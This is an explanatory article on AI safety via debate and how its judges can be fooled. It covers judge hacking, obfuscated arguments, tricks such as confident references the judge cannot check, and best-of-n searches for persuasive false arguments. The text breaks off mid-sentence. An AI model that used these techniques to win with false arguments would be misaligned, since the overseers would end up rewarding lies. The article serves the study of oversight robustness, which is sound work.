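# Using language-model judges to test attacks on AI debate judging

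## AI debate and why its judges must be tested under attack

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticizes it, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems correct feedback when their work is too long or too specialized for people to check. Ordinary training from human feedback relies on a person who can tell whether an output is good. Debate still relies on a person's judgment, but adds a second AI system whose task is to show what is wrong with the first one's answer.

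The judge can be a person or a language model. Either way, the method fails if a debater can learn to win with false arguments.

### How a debate works

Suppose a town council wants to know whether its contract with a bus company lets the company raise fares this year. The contract is 400 pages long, and the councillor acting as judge has not read it. One debater answers no and quotes a clause that freezes fares until December. The other answers yes and quotes a later clause that lifts the freeze if the price of diesel rises by more than 10%. The first debater replies with the price index in the contract's annex, which shows that diesel rose by 6%. The second debater has no reply. The councillor reads one page of transcript and decides that the answer is no.

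In training, the verdict becomes a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Over thousands of questions, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to make the debaters more likely to repeat the kinds of moves that win. Nobody checks the verdicts against the right answers, because the method is meant for questions where nobody can. If the second debater had invented a clause and the first had not objected, the councillor might well have rewarded the invention.

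Irving and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole debate and decides who won, and each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning. Neither agent has to defend a false answer, since they choose their own, but many later experiments assign the sides so that one debater always argues for the wrong answer. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

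The case for trusting a weak judge comes from an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick checks. Alone, the judge can answer only easy questions, H(q). If an agent supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can answer whether there is some x for which H(q, x) is true. If an opponent can then reply, H(q, x, y) must be true for every possible reply y, which is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds more quantifiers (∃ or ∀). If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

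For example, suppose an agent claims to know how many primes there are below one million, and the judge cannot count them. The agent must also state the count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and the opponent says which. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits a single number remains, so the judge can expose a false total by checking about twenty sums and testing whether one number is prime.

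### What the judge has to get right

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting the lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not in others. For it to hold, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw, and the judge must recognize the flaw when shown it. The judge can do this with arithmetic in the prime-counting game, but a person judging a debate about a contract or a medical treatment has to rely on their own opinion of a sentence.

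A debate judge must drop a belief held since before the debate if one side refutes it, but people are prone to belief bias, which means they rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. The judge may also have to check a logical step full of unfamiliar terms. A debater should lose if one point is refuted, even if the others sounded convincing, and "AI safety via debate" (2018) suggests that people might find this rule unnatural. The paper treats a system that admits it does not know as acceptable, but warns that "successful lies could be disastrous". In OpenAI's announcement of the method (2018), Amodei and Irving added that humans "might simply be poor judges".

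To find out whether the opponent makes a difference, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In the bus example, the councillor would hear only the debater assigned to "yes" and could ask it questions, but nobody would bring up the price index unprompted. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest comparison with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments, and used copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and consultants. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy the share fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that chance could easily explain. The two groups started from different levels, so the change within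 each group is better evidence than the gap between their final scores. The result is still encouraging for debate with human judges.

It leaves open what happens once the debaters have trained against the judge. Reward hacking occurs when a system in training learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward signal, so that the reward goes up but the intended behavior does not improve (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors, so that a debater wins without being right. In tests on school mathematics problems, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that the share of answers a model judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training, while the share that were correct stayed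 at 0.20. Google DeepMind researchers, in a post about their own debate experiments, gave the underlying reason that persuading a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default, unless the rules restrain the debaters.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

A judge that decides 95 of every 100 ordinary debates correctly has good average-case robustness, meaning a low error rate over debates drawn from some ordinary distribution. Suppose that its five mistakes all involve the same move, such as a confident reference to a regulation that the judge cannot look up, and that the judge errs whenever this move appears. A debater in training will eventually find the move by chance and win with it, and the training algorithm will then make it more frequent. When half of all debates contain the move, the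 judge is wrong half the time, and when every debate contains it, the judge is always wrong, even though the judge itself has not changed.

A judge has worst-case robustness if its error rate stays low even on the debates that an optimizing debater would choose. These debates include the honest side's replies, so a trick that a capable opponent exposes every time does not reduce robustness. An optimized attack is an argument for a wrong verdict, found by searching or training for what the judge accepts. Optimization pressure is how far that search or training has pushed arguments toward what the judge accepts.

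The 2018 paper included a small demonstration with a model as the judge. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it reached 59.4% accuracy. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. Before each move, a search program with full access to the judge simulated 10,000 continuations. The honest player won 88.9% of the games, so the search helped honesty overall. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were scattered over the digits, but the liar's wins clustered on false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which left the honest player no way to show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. When the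 liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4%.

Accuracy figures from ordinary debates would not have revealed the 8s and 9s. The human results above have the same limit, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements and received no training against the judges, so the 57.6% measures average-case robustness.

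### The first tests with people

In 2018, language models could not hold a serious debate. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that research on the judge need not wait until they could, because people could play both debaters and the judge. They expected debate to improve the answers of judges who can set a bias aside once someone points it out, and to worsen the answers of judges who welcome arguments that support their bias. Their intuition was that a threshold of ability might separate the two outcomes, but they did not know which side of it people fall on.

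Their question for experimenters was "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" makes this a question about the worst case. Honesty could win in an experiment with randomly picked debaters even if practiced debaters would learn to lie successfully. In an earlier informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest expert did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding.

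OpenAI took up the program in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the team began with free-form exchanges and planned to show the transcripts to crowd workers. They then switched to very capable and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. The team settled on short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

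At first, dishonest debaters got away with ignoring awkward questions, pretending not to understand them, or changing the subject. The team responded with a structured format in which each round narrowed the debate towards one disputed claim. This exposed another problem, because a debater could make a vague statement early on and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. Cross-examination solved much of this problem by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater from the point when it made the statement, and quote any contradiction to the judge. The team could only approximate such copies with human debaters.

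The team found no remedy for the next problem, obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020). These are long arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step fails. The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians can show is composite but cannot factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the two statements is false, but identifying which one would require substantial progress toward factoring the number. Checking steps at random does not help much. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks ten has a 1% chance of finding it.

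This failure differs in kind from a judge's weakness for confident references. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says there must be a flaw somewhere. A more careful judge would do no better, so any remedy has to come from the rules of the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each of them a probability. The protocol works under a stability condition, which requires that small changes in those probabilities not overturn the final answer. Nobody had yet tried it with people when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published its research agenda on *Cognitive Science*.

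### What a safety case needs from human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that is trained by debate and then does research inside an AI company. One of its main assumptions, as UK AISI summarizes them, is "good human input", meaning that the judgments used in training must reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that reach the judges. Trained debaters decide which questions those are, so an error rate from ordinary debates cannot show whether this assumption holds.

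The judge in this plan is a model that imitates people. Irving and colleagues expected this in 2018, because human time is expensive and training requires a great many verdicts. The sketch therefore needs a limit on systematic error in both the human judgments and the model's imitation of them. Random errors matter less because they reward lies and truths by accident, which evens out over many debates. But a debater can learn to exploit errors that recur under the same conditions.

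To gather evidence about human judgment, UK AISI suggests trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. Even then, it says, good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to fields without known answers, people may have unidentified biases, and nobody can yet say how low the systematic error must be. UK AISI expected human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. A year later, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, with Irving again a co-author, still called the cognitive and social properties of these judgments "strikingly under-examined".

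Trial debates with untrained debaters would supply average-case evidence. A worst-case test has to search for arguments that fool the judge, by producing many arguments for a wrong answer, seeing which ones the judge accepts, producing more of that kind, and repeating. At OpenAI's limit of ten minutes per debate, one person would need almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to read 10,000 candidate arguments, which is a small search by the standards of machine learning. Sharing the work among many people would take fewer weeks but just as many paid hours, and each round would still have to wait for the previous round's verdicts. Someone who has read fifty versions of the same false argument is also no longer the fresh reader the test was supposed to measure. Model judges have none of these limits. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language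 models. Researchers who want to find optimized attacks therefore run the search against a model judge, and then have to establish how far its verdicts can stand in for a person's.

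## What it means for a language model to stand in for a human judge

Debate research uses model judges in three ways. Some are cheap substitutes for people in an experiment. Developers train others to predict what people would decide. Still others are the actual overseers, in systems where no person reads the debates. When an attack fools a model judge, the judge's role determines how much it matters whether the attack would also fool a person.

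### Three roles for a model judge

Suppose a search finds a false argument that persuades a model judge that the bus company may raise its fares. If the model stands in for the councillor, the argument matters only if it would persuade the councillor too. Transfer is the extent to which an attack found on one judge also moves another judge toward the wrong verdict. A flaw is shared if both model and human judges have it, and private if only one of them does. An attack that exploits a private flaw of the model is a false alarm, because it would not work on people. The search can also miss a private flaw of people, because the model keeps rejecting the arguments that would exploit it, and this error is harder to notice. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses six models as simulated participants in place of people.

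In the safety case sketch based on debate, the judge is a model that predicts human verdicts. Developers show it many debates along with the verdicts people gave, and train it to predict the verdicts people would give on new debates. It can fail by copying a mistake that people make, or by mispredicting how people would react to an argument unlike any in its training data. If it mispredicts, it can reward the false argument about fares even if no councillor would have believed it.

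Training on human judgments can make a model a better or worse judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that developers had fine-tuned on preference data, which are records of which of two answers someone preferred. Most became more robust, but a small one with 3 billion parameters got worse. The paper attributes this to biases in the training data, which can cause a model to "learn and amplify flawed judgment patterns".

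A model judge that is an overseer in its own right supplies the reward or the final decision, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Researchers can then compare its verdicts with the truth, without asking what a person would have said. If the false argument about fares works on this model and on nobody else, the system has still failed, because it uses this model's verdict. Whether results transfer to people matters less here, unless people later audit the decisions.

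### The price of testing on people

The case for a substitute is mostly about money and time. Suppose that half of all readers reach the wrong verdict after an ordinary debate, and that one particular false argument raises this share to 58.6%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) with a conventional 5% significance test. The number of readers they need in each arm, meaning each group that reads the same version, is approximately

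n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.586 × 0.414] / (0.586 − 0.5)² ≈ 520.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. At an assumed $4.50 a reader, testing one argument costs about $2,300. Testing 1,000 candidate arguments costs about $2.3 million, not counting any control group.

The assumed price is realistic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, paid about $16 an hour for a screening survey, plus a platform fee of one third. Their debate sessions took about 11 minutes, so a session at those rates would cost about $3.90. Some responses also have to be discarded because readers rush or fail attention checks. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. A similar loss would raise the price of a usable response to about $5.30 if everyone still gets paid.

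The total cost is more sensitive to the size of the effect. Testing an argument that moved readers from 50% to 70% would take only about 90 readers, which would reduce the cost of testing 1,000 arguments to roughly $400,000. Halving the original effect would quadruple the cost. Researchers could save money by dropping unpromising arguments early, but with 30 readers the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so they would drop many effective arguments too. They would also have to repeat some tests, because even if all 1,000 arguments were useless, about 25 would appear to mislead readers by chance.

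Each arm of this test has 520 verdicts, slightly more than the 507 human decisions that Carro and colleagues collected across five experiments. Their study also includes more than 75,000 model decisions, enough to fill 144 arms. But 520 verdicts from one model are not equivalent to verdicts from 520 readers. Carro and colleagues ran their proprietary models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the output, so a model given the same debate again will usually return the same verdict. Thousands of verdicts from one model therefore describe a single judge precisely but do not show how much people differ from one another.

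### The early case for substitution

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an experiment that trained debaters and a judge together, using versions of the language model Claude 2 for both. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and earned more reward the more strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge learned from the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions.

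The judge improved even as the debaters became more persuasive, which was a promising result for debate. Radhakrishnan listed experiments with people as a next step. In a discussion below the post, the team mentioned that debaters had picked up a stylistic habit in earlier runs with an untrained judge. They conceded that the correct answer looked right at first, then said that a closer look favored the wrong one. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved the problem. A model judge that substitutes for people is supposed to reveal whether such a habit would also work on them, but the experiment had no human readers for comparison.

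In the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman describes model judges as likely "a good proxy for humans during training". The claim is limited, because he presents human judges as the source of trust in the method. He also reports experiments at New York University in which people judged debates between experienced human debaters and chose the right answer 84% of the time. He later asks whether human judging has important blind spots that training cannot remove, a question that model judges can help answer only if they have the same blind spots.

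The largest early study with model judges was Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers replaced human judges with models to save money and time. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, and made about 5 million calls to language models. The judges were usually weaker than the debaters, to imitate people supervising more capable systems.

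Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate also made most judges more accurate than they were when answering alone. On the other tasks, this advantage was small or absent, and when the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate sometimes made it less accurate.

Human judges may not share some of the errors that the model judges made in the 2024 study. The models often favored an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than in other formats. Judges from Google's Gemini family also rated arguments by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, lower than its abilities would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspected that these judges preferred text from their own model family, a preference humans would have no obvious reason to share. They also suggested that debates are unfamiliar to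 these models, because developers mostly train and test them on direct questions. They listed the lack of human judges as a limitation and called for studies with people.

In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had worked on the New York University experiments, gave an example of what can go wrong. He said that the model judge in the debate experiments Khan, Hughes and colleagues published that year sided with a lone advocate about 90% of the time. In this setup, called consultancy, the advocate argues for the wrong answer in half of the sessions. A judge that sides with the advocate 90% of the time can therefore be right in at most 60% of sessions, and is right in only 50% if it accepts true and false claims equally often.

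Debate looks better than consultancy with such a judge partly because the judge so readily believes the consultant. Michael and his co-authors later trained a better-calibrated judge, and stronger debaters still made its verdicts in debate more accurate, so the main result did not depend on this weakness. But Michael concluded that models "aren't really that great at judging and debating", and that the method would probably need a lot of human feedback.

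### Agreement and shared error

Researchers usually check how often a model judge agrees with people before they rely on it. This check is reasonable for many purposes, but it shows little about whether the model shares people's flaws. If two judges decide the same 1,000 debates, each with two possible answers, and each judge gets a different 100 wrong, they disagree on 200 debates and agree on the other 800, which is 80% agreement with no shared errors.

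Suppose two judges each decide the same 1,000 debates, choosing between two sides, and each is wrong on 100. If both are wrong on s debates, they agree on 800 + 2s. If their errors coincide only by chance, s is 10 and they agree on 82% of the debates. If they share half of their errors, they agree on 90%. Agreement ranges only from 80% with no shared errors to 100% with identical errors, and a researcher who does not know the two error rates cannot tell where in that range a pair of judges lies.

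Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, if both judges choose each answer equally often, kappa is 0.6 even though they share no errors. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a stricter test based on kappa. Correlation can be high even if a model consistently gives lower scores than people do. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found a similar pattern with debate speeches. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but the strong models tended to give lower scores than people did.

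Researchers now rely on the same kind of comparison. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabeled a sample of decisions by three model judges without seeing the judges' labels. The models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so the researchers used the models to score their whole benchmark. This result supports using a model judge on ordinary answers like those in the sample, but not on answers that someone has optimized to get past the judge, because the sample contained none.

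How well a language model substitutes for human judges also depends on which people it is replacing. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a model legal cases that professional judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed precedent more closely than the professionals did, and in this respect it resembled students who had taken part in the same research.

Measuring shared error directly requires looking at cases that one judge gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected verdicts from three language models on 84 cases in which an automated judge called Jev was confident and wrong. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's answer. In some of these cases the reference answer may be mistaken, but the overlap is still very large. It suggests that consulting a second model is a poor way to find out whether a flaw is unique to the first. Only human verdicts on the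 same cases can show whether people share the flaw.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Rahman and colleagues collected such verdicts from people and models. Their debates were over claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, and the person could question them over three rounds. Across 448 debate sessions, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

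The team then gave the same claims to model judges. GPT-4o without special instructions was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost exactly as often as people. This accuracy makes it look like a better substitute than it is, because its verdict matched the human verdict in only 67.9% of cases. These figures imply that the person and the model were both wrong in about 14% of cases, whereas unrelated errors would have coincided in about 9%. They therefore shared some weaknesses, but the model was also wrong in fewer than half of the cases that people got wrong.

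Rahman and colleagues also tried to make the model more human by giving each copy a persona, a description with the age, education, politics and pandemic beliefs of a real participant. When the debaters also knew the persona, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The paper presents this as good news for using models as overseers, but it is a bad sign for using them as substitutes for human judges, because the model was supposed to judge like the participants and instead did better than they did. Its agreement with people was 66.1%, no better than without personas. By the same calculation as before, the judges with personas made only about three in ten of the human mistakes.

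Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. The right comparison for all these figures would be how often two people with similar views agree about the same claim, which is probably also well below 100%. People also asked the debaters their own questions, so a person and a model may have based their verdicts on different exchanges.

### Judges who already know the answer

Carro and colleagues put human judges and eight language models through the same procedure, and the human results looked encouraging for debate. Those results come from 92 of the 507 participants. Each saw a true and a false statement about a topic such as supersonic aircraft, chose one and rated their confidence, then read a three-round debate and chose again. The number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53, because 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and only 4 switched the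 other way.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

The changes in accuracy were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B (a small open model from Google). Two other small open models also became less accurate, but not significantly. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and has mixed effects on weaker models.

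The different starting points make this comparison difficult. The proprietary models began at about 85% or higher, probably because the facts were in their training data, while people began below 50%. Gemini 3 Flash could not have gained 16 points, as people did, because it was wrong only 7% of the time before debate. The last column of the table partly corrects for this, and by that measure debate helped GPT-5.2 at least as much as it helped people. A high starting point cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy, although that change was not quite significant. It also cannot explain the result for Gemma-3-4B, which had plenty of room to improve but ended up no more accurate than chance.

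Carro and colleagues tried to remove the confound by instructing models to hold a general belief about each topic, which was true in half of the cases and false in the rest. This lowered accuracy before the debate to about 50%. After the debate, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. These averages hide a difference between models and people. Among the 45 people who began with a false general belief, the share of correct answers rose from 20% to 44%, although this change was not significant on its own. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to hold a false belief, its share of correct answers fell from 17% to 6%.

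That does not necessarily mean the model is harder to persuade than a person. It was told to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these demands may have been contradictory for models. A person who believes something false has not been told to keep believing it. An earlier paper from the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), warned that a model is probably a limited replacement for human judges where prior beliefs matter.

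What a judge already knows matters even more in tests of attacks. A model that knows when Concorde flew can reject a false argument about supersonic aircraft without evaluating the argument. Its resistance is therefore little evidence of how a reader who has only the debate to go on would respond. Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text, like those with QuALITY, largely avoid this problem because the model has to depend on the debaters, as a person would.

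### Checking a claim or trusting a witness

Judges also differ in how they use what the debaters say. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic puzzle and another says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem, so it can check any objection itself. Software tests or a stored solution provide the right verdict for comparison. The study treats the judge as an overseer in its own right, whose verdicts would serve as rewards in training.

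One experiment compared debate with consultancy without an assigned side, using five pairs of debater and judge models. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

To find out why two pairs failed, Elasky and colleagues examined how judges had reached their correct verdicts. In the successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the cases reviewed, with or without a critic. In the other two, they did this far less often when there was a critic. For the judge gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the rate fell from 67–82% in the two versions of consultancy to 16–31% in the two versions of debate. With a critic present, it tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of checking it. In the same two pairs, the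 critic was also no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to tell which of these differences caused the failures, or to rule out that more capable models simply do better at everything.

If the model is an overseer, researchers would need to test before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge still checks claims after hearing the critic. If the model is a substitute for a human judge, they would also need to know what people do in the same position. The councillor with a 400-page contract might look up the clause that a debater quotes, or might take the debater's word for it. Tests using a model that always looks up the clause will miss attacks that work on trusting readers. If the model never looks it up, the tests will flag arguments that a careful reader would reject within a minute.

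## Selecting the most persuasive of many arguments

The simplest way to search for an argument that fools a judge is to write many and keep the one that the judge scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-n selection. Suppose a debater has to argue that the bus company may raise its fares. A language model writes n versions, with some randomness so that they differ, and the judge scores each one, for example by giving the probability that the answer is yes. With n = 1 this is an ordinary debate, and a larger n means a longer search.

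Best-of-n selection needs only the judge's verdicts, so it can be used on any judge that returns them, including a commercial model behind a paid interface or, at far greater cost, a person. Some other attacks need access to a model's internal parameters, and reinforcement learning requires retraining the debater. The main limit of best-of-n selection is that it cannot find an argument the debater never writes.

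A researcher can select arguments using only yes-or-no verdicts, but many arguments will tie. If the judge accepts 300 of 1,000 arguments, the researcher can only pick one of the 300 at random. Numerical scores can also leave many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge gave equal scores in 67% of the comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Choosing by these scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. In a test with two candidates, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this figure to 61%.

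### How rare a flaw the search can find

Suppose that a fraction p of the debater's arguments happen to hit a flaw in the judge. The chance that n independent arguments all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one argument in a thousand hits the flaw (p = 0.001), a search with n = 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. With n = 1,000 the chance is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 arguments. The flaw still matters, because a debater that plays 100,000 debates in training will hit it about 100 times and be rewarded each time.

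A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence unless it was large. If 20 arguments in a row fail, we can say with 95% confidence only that there is no flaw that more than about 14% of arguments would exploit. After 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every question. Suppose only one question in 50 has the flaw, and 5% of the arguments on that question trigger it. The average p is still 0.001, but the best way to search is different. A researcher who can generate 50,000 arguments would expect to find the flaw on one question by writing 1,000 arguments for each of 50 questions, and on about 32 questions by writing 20 for each of 2,500.

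### Measuring the pressure

The usual measure of optimization pressure compares the arguments that survive selection with those the debater writes unaided. For best-of-n selection it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 2.0 at n = 20 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms in the way that the bit belongs to logarithms of base 2.

The formula comes from ranking all possible arguments by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An unselected argument is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. Selection multiplies the frequency of arguments at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is large near the top and almost zero elsewhere. The formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected arguments, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A typical winner is about 8 times as common after selection as before with n = 20, and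 about 370 times as common with n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly, rising by 3.9 nats when n increases fiftyfold from 20 to 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact if the model rarely writes the same thing twice, but it can also be far too high. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the frequency of the better one, so the true pressure never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n is. The same limit applies to a judge that says only yes or no and accepts half of all arguments. Selecting the best of 1,000 arguments against such a judge therefore applies much less pressure than the formula suggests.

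### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

If every candidate argues for a wrong answer, any rise in the judge's score is a success for the attack. In training, the candidates include right and wrong answers, and selection can improve both the score and the answers for a while. Over-optimization begins when the score keeps rising but the answers get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human verdicts was too expensive, so they used a large model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models to predict the large model's preferences, and used best-of-n selection to find the answers that a small model scored highest. As n increased, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

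A simple curve described the true quality:

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over unselected answers and d is the square root of the pressure in nats. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the pressure. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at 4 nats, or n ≈ 150. The return to the starting level comes at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million candidates. A small search can therefore end while quality is still rising, and give no sign of the decline to come.

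Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between a judge's score and true quality. The first is random error in the score, which leads selection to favor some answers only because error raised their scores. Under their assumptions, this slows the improvement in true quality but cannot reverse it. A reversal requires answers so unusual that the patterns the judge learned no longer hold. For example, a judge may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and selection then finds answers so long that this is no longer true. Gao and colleagues also warn against using nats to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning used far more nats than best-of-n selection for a similar effect.

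*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is a larger, updated study of how much selection pressure a trained judge can withstand. Its judges were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger model, and were used to select from up to 8,192 answers. The best true quality that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, ten times as much data supports at most about 2.3 more nats of selection pressure, or roughly a tenfold increase in the number of answers. This matters most for a judge trained to predict human verdicts, as in the safety case sketch, because each verdict costs money and the returns diminish quickly.

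Scores from language models that judge without such training also diverge from the truth. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them. As n rose from 1 to 16, the share of selected programs that the judge approved rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the software tests rose only from 27% to 29%. When a larger model from the same family judged the same programs, the share of its selections that it approved was still 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. Quality stayed flat here instead of falling, but the judge's approval became almost useless as a sign of quality. No opponent pointed out the errors, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate.

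### Why the winner's score is too high

Luck usually inflates the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a model judge answers with some randomness, and false arguments persuade it 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across arguments. A researcher collects ten verdicts on each of 1,000 arguments, so each measured success rate has a standard error of about 14.5 points. The highest-scoring argument will appear to succeed about 80% of the time, but its true success rate will be about 35%.

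Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the formula behind this gap. Let s² be the variance of the true success rates and e² the variance of the measurement error. On average, only the fraction

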